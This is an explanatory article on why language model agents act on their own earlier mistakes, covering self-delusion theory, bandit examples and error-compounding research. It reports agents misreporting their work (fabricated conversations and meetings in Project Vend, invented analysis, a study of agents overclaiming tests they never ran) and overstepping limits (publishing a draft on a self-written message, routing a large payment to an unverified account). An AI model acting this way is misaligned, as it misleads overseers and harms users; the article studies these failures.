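# Language model agents conditioning on their own earlier errors

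## What happens when an agent reads its own mistakes?

A language model agent is a language model that alternates between acting, by writing text or calling a software tool, and reading the results. Before writing each new word, it reads everything so far in the task, including its own earlier text. This usually helps, since the agent can use a plan it wrote at the start to guide a step an hour later. But a false statement also stays in the text, and the agent rereads it before every later step. Agents sometimes then proceed as though the statement were true, and there are several competing explanations of why.

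Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, in which the model Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. To get past a thirsty guard, the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to him. In later remakes the guard wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. The agent decided several times that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard.

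The agent's design suggests how a mistake could last that long. Zhang's software kept the agent's actions in the text the model read, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model also maintained a list of goals (a primary, a secondary and a tertiary one, plus some for exploration and contingencies). A wrong assumption that reached a summary or a goal would therefore persist after the turn that produced it. *Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst form of this, in which misinformation about the state of the game spreads through the goals and summaries, takes a long time to undo, and leaves the agent pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. In one instance, the model proposed entering and leaving a house to get a guard to move. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same text and tried to point out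 hallucinations, but this critic also caused some of the fixations.

The TEA episode is imperfect evidence because we have to infer how the first wrong guess became a written goal. *Gemini 2.5* discusses the episode alongside fixations that came from goal-setting, but does not reproduce the goals the agent wrote during those hours. The first guess also came from outside the run, from what the model had learned about the remakes. When Zhang told the model in a second run to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the game, it avoided several such hallucinations. This result helps explain where the false ideas came from more than why they lasted.

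In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent invented the falsehood itself. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. On March 31, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, which never took place, in which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After repeating this to puzzled staff, it returned to normal.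 Anthropic does not claim to know what triggered the episode, and adds that parts of the setup really were deceptive.

Both models date from 2025, but the pattern has also appeared in a much newer one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 misdescribed what a script in a research project did. The model also wrote a ranked analysis of how hostile reviewers might attack the resulting paper, based on a study structure it had not checked. It presented this analysis as confidently as the measured numbers beside it. When the researcher noticed inconsistencies and challenged them, the model checked the source documents and admitted it had made the claims up. This single session shows only that the pattern still occurs and that a challenge can end it.

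### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, x_1 to x_{t−1}, and returns a probability for every possible next token, written p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. For its coding-agent tests of *Gemini 2.5*, Google limited the choice to at most the 1,024 most likely tokens, dropped the least likely ones that together made up about the last 1% of the probability, and otherwise left the model's probabilities unchanged. With such settings, a token with a 10% probability is picked about one time in ten. Other systems always pick the most likely token. This removes chance, but the token can still be a guess, because the most likely of many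 candidates may still have a low probability.

When a model guesses, the text records the guess but not the model's uncertainty. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about a research paper whose author it does not know, and guesses "Maxwell". Before the guess, the model's probabilities might have covered dozens of names. Afterwards, the text names Maxwell as the author in the same words it would contain if the model had known. The model bases its next prediction on that text, and may then treat Maxwell's authorship as an established fact.

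A model's "belief" here refers to these probabilities. For example, a model believes that Maxwell wrote the paper if it gives high probability to continuations that would make sense only if he did. This use of the word doesn't assume that the model is conscious or sincere.

### The history and its labels

An agent's work on a task forms a trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and observations. An action is any text the model generates: a claim, a line of reasoning, a call to a tool. An observation is text that reaches the model from outside, such as a user's request or the output of a program. If o_0 is the opening request, the trajectory runs o_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2 and so on. Before it produces action a_t, the model reads the history

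h_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

and the software samples the action, token by token, from p(a_t | h_t).

An agent's actions and observations differ greatly in their value as evidence. A directory listing shows which files exist, but the model's own remark that a file exists is not evidence that it does, unless the model had already looked. Both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, formally separated only by role labels, which are markers that the surrounding software inserts to show where a user's message, a tool result or the model's own turn begins. The labels are also tokens, so the model has to learn from training what each one implies about the text that follows it. Learning to predict tokens does not by itself make the model discount text under its own label.

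The labels can also fail to show who wrote what. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking a coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five real typos. It then wrote itself a message saying that they were all intentional and that it should publish, and it published the draft. When asked about this, it replied that the message had come from Dwyer. The model may have generated a user's turn and later misread it, or the software around the model may have attached the wrong label; the exchange alone does not settle which. Either way, the agent acted on its own message as if it were an instruction from its user. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer insists that the fault is distinct from hallucination and from loose permissions.

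Long tasks add a complication, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent a notebook for this reason, as the full history of the shop would not have fitted. Many agents now keep notes of this sort, or rewrite a running summary as they go. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, study an agent of the second kind and write its memory at step t as

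p_t = f(g, p_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where g is the current subtask and f is the language model. (The letter p stands for the memory here, and not for a probability.) The old memory is an input to the new one, so an error can survive simply because the model copies it forward.

Choi and colleagues present one trajectory in which an agent in a simulated household carried errors forward in its memory. The incoming memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, but the new observation placed the agent in the kitchen and described the pot as empty. In a single update, the model corrected the location but kept the substance. The claim about the pot persisted through further observations of an empty pot, then became ambiguous and finally dropped out without the model ever correcting it. The location error came back after its correction. The agents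 ran on small models of two or three billion parameters, and the researchers chose the trajectory after the fact, so it cannot show how common such errors are. It does show that an error can persist even when the model's input contains evidence against it.

Notes can also carry a distortion into later tasks. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent during a clean-up job to go ahead without checking. The agent writes down "do not ask for confirmation", a broader rule than the user gave, and in a later session routes a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. After the first session, the note is the only record of what the user said unless the agent also keeps the transcript. Keeping the transcript doesn't fully prevent the problem, because agents can overgeneralise from transcripts too.

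### Which training shows a model its own words?

Whether a model has learned to treat its own text as possibly wrong presumably depends on whether its training included text it generated. Developers train current agents in roughly three stages, which differ in whether they include such text.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, nearly all of it written by people. The developers adjust the model's parameters to make the real next token as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the whole collection. At each position, the model is given what the author actually wrote so far. If the author wrote "Faraday" where the model would have guessed "Maxwell", the model is penalised for the poor prediction and the sequence continues from "Faraday". The wrong guess never enters the history, so the model gets no practice at continuing from it.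 Some of the text on today's web comes from other language models, but the model in training is still reading text it did not produce.

In supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, developers continue with the same objective on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers, well-conducted conversations and successful uses of tools. These usually come from people or other models. In Choi and colleagues' work, for example, the baseline agent learned during supervised training to write each memory from a reference memory that someone else had supplied, but in use it had to write each memory from the one it had just produced. Developers sometimes also collect a model's own answers, filter or correct them, and use the result as demonstrations, so the model trains on some of its own phrasing but fewer of its own mistakes. *Gemini 2.5* mentions both specially generated data and human revision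 of responses for safety training.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a program that checks an answer. For the safety training of *Gemini 2.5*, it came from a model of human preferences combined with a second language model that graded responses against written criteria. Every history in this stage contains the model's own earlier tokens, including bad guesses, and the score reflects what followed from them. Such data are called on-policy, while data produced by people or other models are called off-policy.

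A model probably learns more about its own errors this way when its attempts are longer. In one short reply, it sees only the mistakes it made a few sentences earlier. In training on long tasks with tools, it can wrongly assume that a file exists, try to open it and read the error message, all within one scored trajectory.

### The question

Researchers have described three behaviours that might share a cause. In snowballing, a model makes further false claims to support an earlier false claim. In self-conditioning, a model's error rate on a long task rises when its history contains its own errors. In failures of self-correction, a model asked to review its work does not fix its mistake.

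Agents also misreport what they have done. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions, and inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment they found. An agent that claims to have run a test it never ran has the record of its tool calls in its history, so a false report can be the first false statement in a trajectory, rather than a result of the agent believing an earlier one.

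One possible cause of the other cases is that models are trained to imitate people. People who write an author's name have usually looked it up or remembered it, so a model trained to predict their text learns that a name on the page is good evidence of who the author is. Douglas and colleagues argue that the model then draws the same inference from a name it made up, a fault known as self-delusion. If they are right, a larger model trained on more of the same text would have the fault too, and training the model on its own attempts should fix it.

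The opening cases do not fit this account neatly. Gemini 2.5 had been through reinforcement learning before it played *Pokémon*, so either that training was of the wrong kind or amount, or something other than imitating people who knew more than they wrote kept the agent looking for the TEA. Repetition may be another explanation. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. This observation is anecdotal, but such a tendency would preserve a false goal whether or not the model took its own words as evidence.

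## Why would a perfect imitator believe its own guesses?

An agent can be built by recording experts at work, training a model to predict what they do next, and then carrying out its predictions. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind argue that this can fail even when the predictions are perfect, if the experts knew something that the recordings leave out. The model then treats its own earlier actions as though an expert had chosen them, and infers things from them that it has no evidence for.

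The idea is older than today's language models. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) illustrates it with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes a first value, updates her estimates, and simulates a second value from her model. She would never treat the simulated value as new data, because it only reflects what she already believed. Now suppose the source of the series produces a third value that depends on her simulated one. She can learn from the third value, and she needs to remember the second to interpret it, but she still learns nothing from the second value itself. A language model reading its own text is in a similar position, except that pretraining gave it no practice at telling simulated values from data.

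### The prize and the frog

The smallest example in *Shaking the foundations* has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert, who knows where the prize is, always opens the right box. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the opened box, and o is the result.

A model learns from records of the expert that show a and o but leave out θ. Half the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize (P(prize | a) = 1). Both predictions are correct. If you watched the expert reach for box 1, you could be certain that the prize was in it.

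Now the model acts in the expert's place. It has no access to θ, so it picks a box at random, according to its own probabilities. Suppose it picks box 1. Its next prediction is again P(prize | a = 1) = 1, because in the records a prize followed every time the expert opened box 1. It would also have given a prize probability 1 after picking box 2, although the true chance is 1/2 in both cases.

The expert's choice was evidence about θ because θ had caused it. The model uses the same learned prediction for its own choice, even though that choice came from a random draw and is no evidence about θ.

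### Conditioning and intervening

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the general distinction with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer runs the sprinkler for longer in some seasons than in others, and the season also affects how much it rains. If you notice that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, you learn something about the season, and therefore about the rain. Switching it on yourself for ten minutes still wets the pavement, but you learn nothing about the season.

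Conditioning on the sprinkler means updating your beliefs as in the first case. Intervening, written do(a), means treating its setting as fixed from outside, so that it has its usual effects but is not evidence about its usual causes. In the box example, intervening leaves the belief about θ where it was, at 1/2. The chance of a prize is then an average over the two arrangements:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2

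Ortega and colleagues also write out what the agent should believe about θ once it has seen the result o. If it conditions on its action, the belief is

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

and if it intervenes, the belief is

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The denominators only make the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas differ by one factor, P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. Both formulas keep the factor for the result, so an agent that intervenes can still learn from the results of its actions.

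In the box example, if the agent finds a frog, the first formula can't define the model's prediction of what comes next, because the expert never opens that box and every term is zero. To see how the two kinds of agent respond to a bad outcome, we need an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues' version has five arms, and θ is the best one. The best arm pays a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1.

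An imitator that doesn't know θ starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, that is evidence against arm 3 being the best, because this result has a probability of 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it isn't.

An imitator that intervenes uses only this. Its weight for arm 3 is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and its weight for each of the other four arms is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Its belief in arm 3 becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 0.08.

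An imitator that conditions on its own actions also treats its pull as evidence about which arm is best. An expert pulls an arm with probability 0.6 if it is the best and 0.1 if it is not, so the pull favours arm 3 by 6 to 1. The weights become 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 for arm 3 and 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 for each of the other four. The imitator's belief that arm 3 is best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.06), or about 0.33, even though the pull lost.

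The 6 to 1 from the action outweighs the 1 to 3 from the result, leaving 2 to 1 in favour of arm 3 over each of the others. The same happens on every further pull of that arm, so the more often it fails to pay, the more the conditioning imitator trusts it:

| Unrewarded pulls of arm 3 | Belief in arm 3 when conditioning | Belief in arm 3 when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
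| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The hunt for the TEA in *Pokémon Blue* may have worked this way. People who spend hours looking for an item in a game usually have some reason to think it exists, so in records of human play, a longer search is stronger evidence that the item is there. A model that treated its own searching as the same kind of evidence could assign a higher probability to the item existing the longer it failed to find it. This is only one interpretation, and nobody measured the model's probabilities during the episode.

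Ortega and colleagues ran both kinds of imitator for twenty rounds, with arm 1 as the best arm. Of the three conditioning runs, one settled on arm 3 almost at once, one spent most of its pulls on arm 2, and one found arm 1. All three intervening runs tried several arms first and then pulled arm 1 in eight or nine of their last ten rounds. These runs illustrate the difference, but three per condition are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The intervening runs were also a little lucky, since the expert they imitate would pull arm 1 only about six times in ten.

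Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the larger test in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They used a version of the same bandit in which the feedback on whether an arm was correct is sometimes wrong, and averaged over 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. Where conditioning failed, the imitator picked an arm at random and kept pulling it. In one setting shown in detail, it was still performing at chance, one in five, after 2,000 steps. The imitator that intervened matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

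The case where feedback is pure noise shows where the one in five comes from. In that case, a conditioning imitator's sequence of pulls has exactly the same probabilities as that of an expert who has been given a random arm as a tip, so the imitator behaves like a competent expert acting on a false tip. Informative feedback can correct the tip, but only if it outweighs the imitator's own pulls, which the imitator treats as evidence.

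Whether a perfect imitator believes its own guesses depends on how good the expert was. Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries between settings where conditioning worked and where it failed, and it worked over a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the expert had pulled the best arm with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15, a pull would favour an arm by less than 3 to 1. One unrewarded pull would then lower the belief in that arm from 0.20 to 0.18. A model's own actions are weaker evidence when it imitates careless people, so imitating better experts can make this fault worse.

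The imitators in these bandit tests directly implement the two formulas, so the tests show what the formulas imply but don't show that a trained network behaves the same way. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control simulated robots. In one task, the expert knew how fast a simulated cheetah should run, while the imitator could see only whether it was currently above or below that speed. Seeing its last five steps should have helped the imitator work out the target, but the network trained on recordings of the expert did worse with this history than without it. That fits an imitator that has learned to repeat its last action, although distribution shift, the mismatch between the histories in the recordings and those the imitator produces, could have the same effect.

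### What a sentence leaves out

Ortega and colleagues carry the argument over to language with an example of four words. A user writes the first word, x_1, the model writes the second, x_2, the user writes the third, x_3, and the model has to predict the fourth. Here θ stands for anything that shaped a human author's words without appearing among them. If a person had written all three words, the right belief about θ would be

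P(θ | x_1, x_2, x_3) ∝ P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2) P(x_2 | θ, x_1) P(x_1 | θ) P(θ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Since the model wrote x_2 itself, without access to θ, the factor P(x_2 | θ, x_1) should go. A language model doesn't calculate any of these terms, and its developers don't need to know what θ is. They train it to predict the next word directly. But the training text came from people who did have access to θ, so a model that predicts the text perfectly has to give the same predictions as this formula with the factor left in.

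For a factual claim, θ is what the author knew. Take the model from the previous section that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. Suppose it finds ten names equally likely, and suppose people who name an author in that sort of sentence are right 95% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other nine names. Before writing the name, the model gives Maxwell a probability of 10%. After reading the name on the page, it gives Maxwell 95%, although the only thing that has happened is its own random draw. In the bandit's terms, the written name favours Maxwell over any single rival by 171 to 1, which a mild doubt from the user would not outweigh.

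The hidden variable can also be something the author worked out before writing. Mathematicians who write that a proof splits into four cases have usually already found the four cases on scratch paper. A model can write the same sentence before it has found any of the cases. It will then tend to produce four, whether or not the problem has four, because that is how such texts continue.

Intentions are harder to classify. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a user tells a language model to choose a number, asks it several questions, and then asks which number it chose. When a person says they have thought of a number, the number in their head shapes all their answers. The model's later report is not by itself evidence that it chose a number earlier, because it produces the report from a history that by then includes the final question.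 A model that conditions on having "chosen" a number will answer as if there had been one all along.

In other cases, however, a model can settle a matter by writing it down. If it names a story character Anna, that is the character's name, and the model should keep using it. The same goes for naming a variable in a program or deciding to start with the second of two subtasks. Ortega and colleagues cover this possibility in a remark on the boxes. If opening a box determined where the prize was, so that a caused θ instead of the other way round, then choosing box 1 would guarantee that the prize was there, and intervening would give the same answer as conditioning. An agent that treated its own plans as uninformative would have trouble sticking to them. The argument concerns claims about things that the agent's words do not determine.

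*Shaking the foundations* offers little direct evidence about language models. It opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. Ortega and colleagues attribute the repeated error to the chatbot's conditioning on its own sentences. The example is an odd one for their purpose, because the customer has stated the hidden fact outright, and by their own account such informative observations should remove most of the problem.

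### More data, larger models and better evidence

Ortega and colleagues argue that the usual remedies for a model's errors, more data or a larger model, don't remove this one. A larger dataset of the same kind brings the model's estimate of P(prize | a) closer to the true value, which is 1.

The records don't contain enough information to predict how often a guessing imitator will win. Suppose that in one world an expert knows which of two boxes holds the prize, and in another somebody slips the prize into whichever box the player opens. Both worlds produce the same records, half "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", but a guessing imitator wins half the time in the first world and every time in the second. No method of learning from these records alone can tell which prediction is right, however many records there are, because the worlds differ in whether the prize's location causes the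 player's choice or the reverse. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who has private information and always profits, whether buying or selling. A model trained on a million of those trades would have no losses in its data, so it would predict a profit from any trade it made up.

Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not show the imitator what follows from its own mistakes. Suppose the expert in one record pulled arm 1 first, and the model would have pulled arm 3. An expert who started with arm 3 in another record was probably acting on a different θ, so that record shows what happens when arm 3 is a good choice. The model needs examples of what happens when it pulls arm 3 by mistake. Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an informed expert who can say what they would have done at each point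 in the model's own attempts. They also warn that if a model's text ends up in its own training data, retraining will confirm its delusions.

This argument needs some qualification for real text, because a larger model knows more and so has fewer facts hidden from it. If it has learned who wrote the paper, it won't have to guess, and the extra factor can do little harm. Scale should therefore reduce the number of bad guesses, but by this argument it shouldn't change how the model responds to the bad guesses it still makes.

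The web also differs from a set of expert recordings because people guess, get corrected and change their minds in public. A model can learn from this that a written claim is sometimes wrong. The experts in the theory don't need to be all-knowing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends a line of follow-up work to hidden variables that the expert only partly knows and that change during the task. A model takes weaker evidence from an assertion when the author is less reliable, as with the noisier expert in the bandit, but that evidence doesn't fall to zero, which is the right value for a pure guess.

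Role labels could make a bigger difference. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating x and do(x) as different symbols that the model has to learn separately, and the model could in principle use a label to tell them apart. But if the training examples under the model's own label are all good answers by knowledgeable people, the model will learn to trust that text more.

Informative observations help without any change to the model. If the imitator can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action provides no further evidence about θ. Observations that nearly reveal θ help almost as much. Suppose a sign on the bandit names arm 1 as the best, and the imitator is 99% sure that the sign is right. If it pulls arm 3 anyway, conditioning on that pull raises its belief in arm 3 from 0.25% to about 1.5%. The inference is still mistaken, but it hardly affects what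 the imitator does next. Similarly, "Maxwell" shouldn't be much of a concern for a user who pastes the first page of the research paper into the conversation. Ortega and colleagues expect many domains to be like this.

An agent that can look things up is therefore safer than one that can't, provided it does so. But if it has already written that a file exists and treats this as known, it has less reason to check the directory.

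### When a model's own words are evidence

So far, the model's actions have been guesses, and a guess is no evidence about θ. But much of what a language model writes is the result of computation. When it multiplies two long numbers step by step, most of the digits it writes are correct, and the next step depends on them.

The two numbers in the question determine every digit of their product, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from writing down the steps. But a language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If it cannot recompute an earlier result in time, that result gives it information when it produces the next token, even though it wrote the result itself.

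He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Ceiling of a Task*. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. They prove that on some problems this limits the accuracy any transformer can reach without the content of its written reasoning, however it is trained. They then tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, erasing the models' written reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning.

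Erasing text goes further than treating it as an intervention, because the model can still read text it treats as an intervention. But in a stretch of reasoning with no tool results, the two would affect the model's beliefs in the same way. If the model treated each of its own tokens as an intervention, a thousand tokens of reasoning could not change its belief about the answer. Applying the remedy for the two boxes to every generated token would therefore remove most of what makes reasoning models good at mathematics.

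The reliance on earlier steps that makes written reasoning useful also lets errors through, as Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to do multiplication and a path-finding puzzle. Without written steps, the model began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers, whereas with them it was almost always right. They then replaced single numbers in the model's working. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the middle of 8493 × 7. The model could have checked the carry against the numbers in the question, but it continued from the altered digit and arrived at 59,471 instead of 59,451. Sometimes it ignored an altered value, mostly in easy steps such as multiplying by 1, where it had learned to copy the other number directly.

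Written reasoning can also help with facts, which is a more serious challenge to the argument. If a model took each of its own statements as coming from someone who knew, its confidence should rise as it wrote, whether or not it was right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, measuring calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved steadily as they reasoned.

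Better problem-solving doesn't account for all of this. On a set of trivia questions, one reasoning model answered 72.7% correctly and its non-reasoning counterpart 71.8%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points for the reasoning model and 13 for the other. In an example about ancient Athens, the reasoning model's confidence in "Cleisthenes" rose when it recalled a supporting detail, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. Writing out its reasoning had led it to recall relevant things it had learned in training. When Yoon and colleagues removed passages in which the model tries alternatives or backtracks, calibration got significantly worse.

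Reasoning text also tends to contain phrases like "I think" and "maybe", which ordinary chat models rarely write. This may matter for self-delusion because people write "maybe Maxwell" when they are unsure, so a model that has learned from them should treat a hedged guess as much weaker evidence than a flat assertion. The hedge preserves some of the uncertainty that a flat assertion would lose. The non-reasoning models did not become significantly better calibrated as they wrote, and some showed signs of getting worse, which is closer to what the argument predicts. But Yoon and colleagues measured the confidence that models stated when asked, which can differ from the probabilities they use to choose the next word.

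These results call for a change at one specific point in the derivation. To get from the first formula to the second, Ortega and colleagues assume that the agent chooses its action independently of θ. That is correct for a random choice between two boxes. For a language model in general, the belief should be

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) Q(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

where Q(a | θ) is the probability that this particular model would write a if θ were true. If the model is guessing, Q is the same for every θ, so it cancels, and we are back at intervening. If the model gets a carried digit right 91% of the time and writes each of the nine wrong digits 1% of the time, then the digit on the page favours itself over each of the others by 91 to 1, and the model should rely on it. Conditioning on a human author is correct only when the model is as reliable as that author. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) takes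 a similar middle position: generated tokens can supply extra computing steps and a lasting record, but they may be wrong, and later computation may ignore them.

So a model can reasonably learn something from its own words, but it may trust them too much. A model that has learned how far to trust human authors may trust itself to the same degree. The excess trust may be small for a step in a multiplication. It should be largest where people would have looked something up or been present, and the model could only make something up, as when the shopkeeping agent in *Project Vend* reported its conversation with Sarah.

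## What else could make errors follow errors?

Suppose an agent writes that a configuration file exists when it doesn't, and its work goes badly for the next hour. Self-delusion could explain this, because the agent may have read its own guess as a report from someone who had checked the disk. But errors can also follow errors for reasons that don't involve hidden information, and some of these are simpler. These explanations predict different results when someone changes the agent's history, training or feedback.

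### Unlucky steps and hard tasks

The simplest possibility is that one error has no influence on the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling auto-regressive language models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

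For an agent, we can count steps instead of tokens. If each step succeeds with probability p, then all t steps succeed with probability p^t. With p = 0.99, the chance that every step succeeds falls to 50% after about 69 steps and to about 37% after 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state that this formula assumes accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. They also draw the more hopeful conclusion that small gains in p make much longer tasks feasible. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length at which the model has an even chance of success from 69 steps to 693.

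Under these assumptions, an earlier mistake can still make later results wrong. An agent that misreads one number while keeping a running total will have the wrong total on every later line, even if it does every later addition correctly. To avoid counting one error many times, Sinha and colleagues score each step by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

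Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens differ too much to share a single error rate. Most follow easily from grammar and the preceding text, and perhaps one in ten depends on something further back. If a model could plausibly get only 20 tokens wrong in a 1,000-token answer, with a 1% chance of error on each, the answer would be correct 82% of the time. Applying the same 1% rate to all 1,000 tokens gives 0.004%. This is a good reason to doubt that long answers are bound to fail, although nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. Errors could also cluster under their model, because they expect the text after a consequential mistake to stay consistent with it.

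There was once decent evidence that agents fail at a constant rate. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how success falls as tasks take people longer. A constant risk of failure per minute of human working time would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and this fitted the data fairly well. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on for every model. On Hamilton's typical estimate, the risk eight minutes into a task would be less than half the risk after one minute.

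A falling risk would count against any theory in which mistakes cause more mistakes, but Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind can't show how risk changes within a task. Suppose that, at every task length, half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The agent completes 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute ones, a drop of a quarter. Between sixty and seventy minutes, its success rate drops by only a tenth, from 27% to 25%, because nearly all its successes at those lengths come from the easy half. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. A suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk rose within each task, as self-delusion would suggest.

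Differences in task difficulty also create runs of errors. If an agent gets step five wrong, the task is probably one of the harder ones, so step six is more likely to go wrong too, even if the error at step five didn't cause it. Ordinary logs therefore can't show that errors cause further errors. To test this, an experimenter has to change the history while keeping the task the same. If earlier errors don't cause later ones, replacing a wrong step with a right one should not affect how well the agent carries out the next step.

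### Does length do the damage?

The model also has more text to read at a late step than at an early one. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, with 200,000 prompts in all. The formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. They propose that the errors come from attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text and produce a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

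Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accuracy in Raju and Netrapalli's model therefore holds up for longer and then drops faster, and this could look as if early mistakes were causing later ones.

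The formula matched most of the data well but failed completely on one task. The fit supports the shape of the curve more than the proposed mechanism, because a version in which the small inaccuracies are uncorrelated fitted about as well.

Zhao found a more direct sign that length matters. In four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao gave a model the same problem at two lengths and compared its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on them every time. Mistakes in the extra steps are an unlikely cause, since they come later. The largest contributor appeared to be the longer lists of data in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens on one model.

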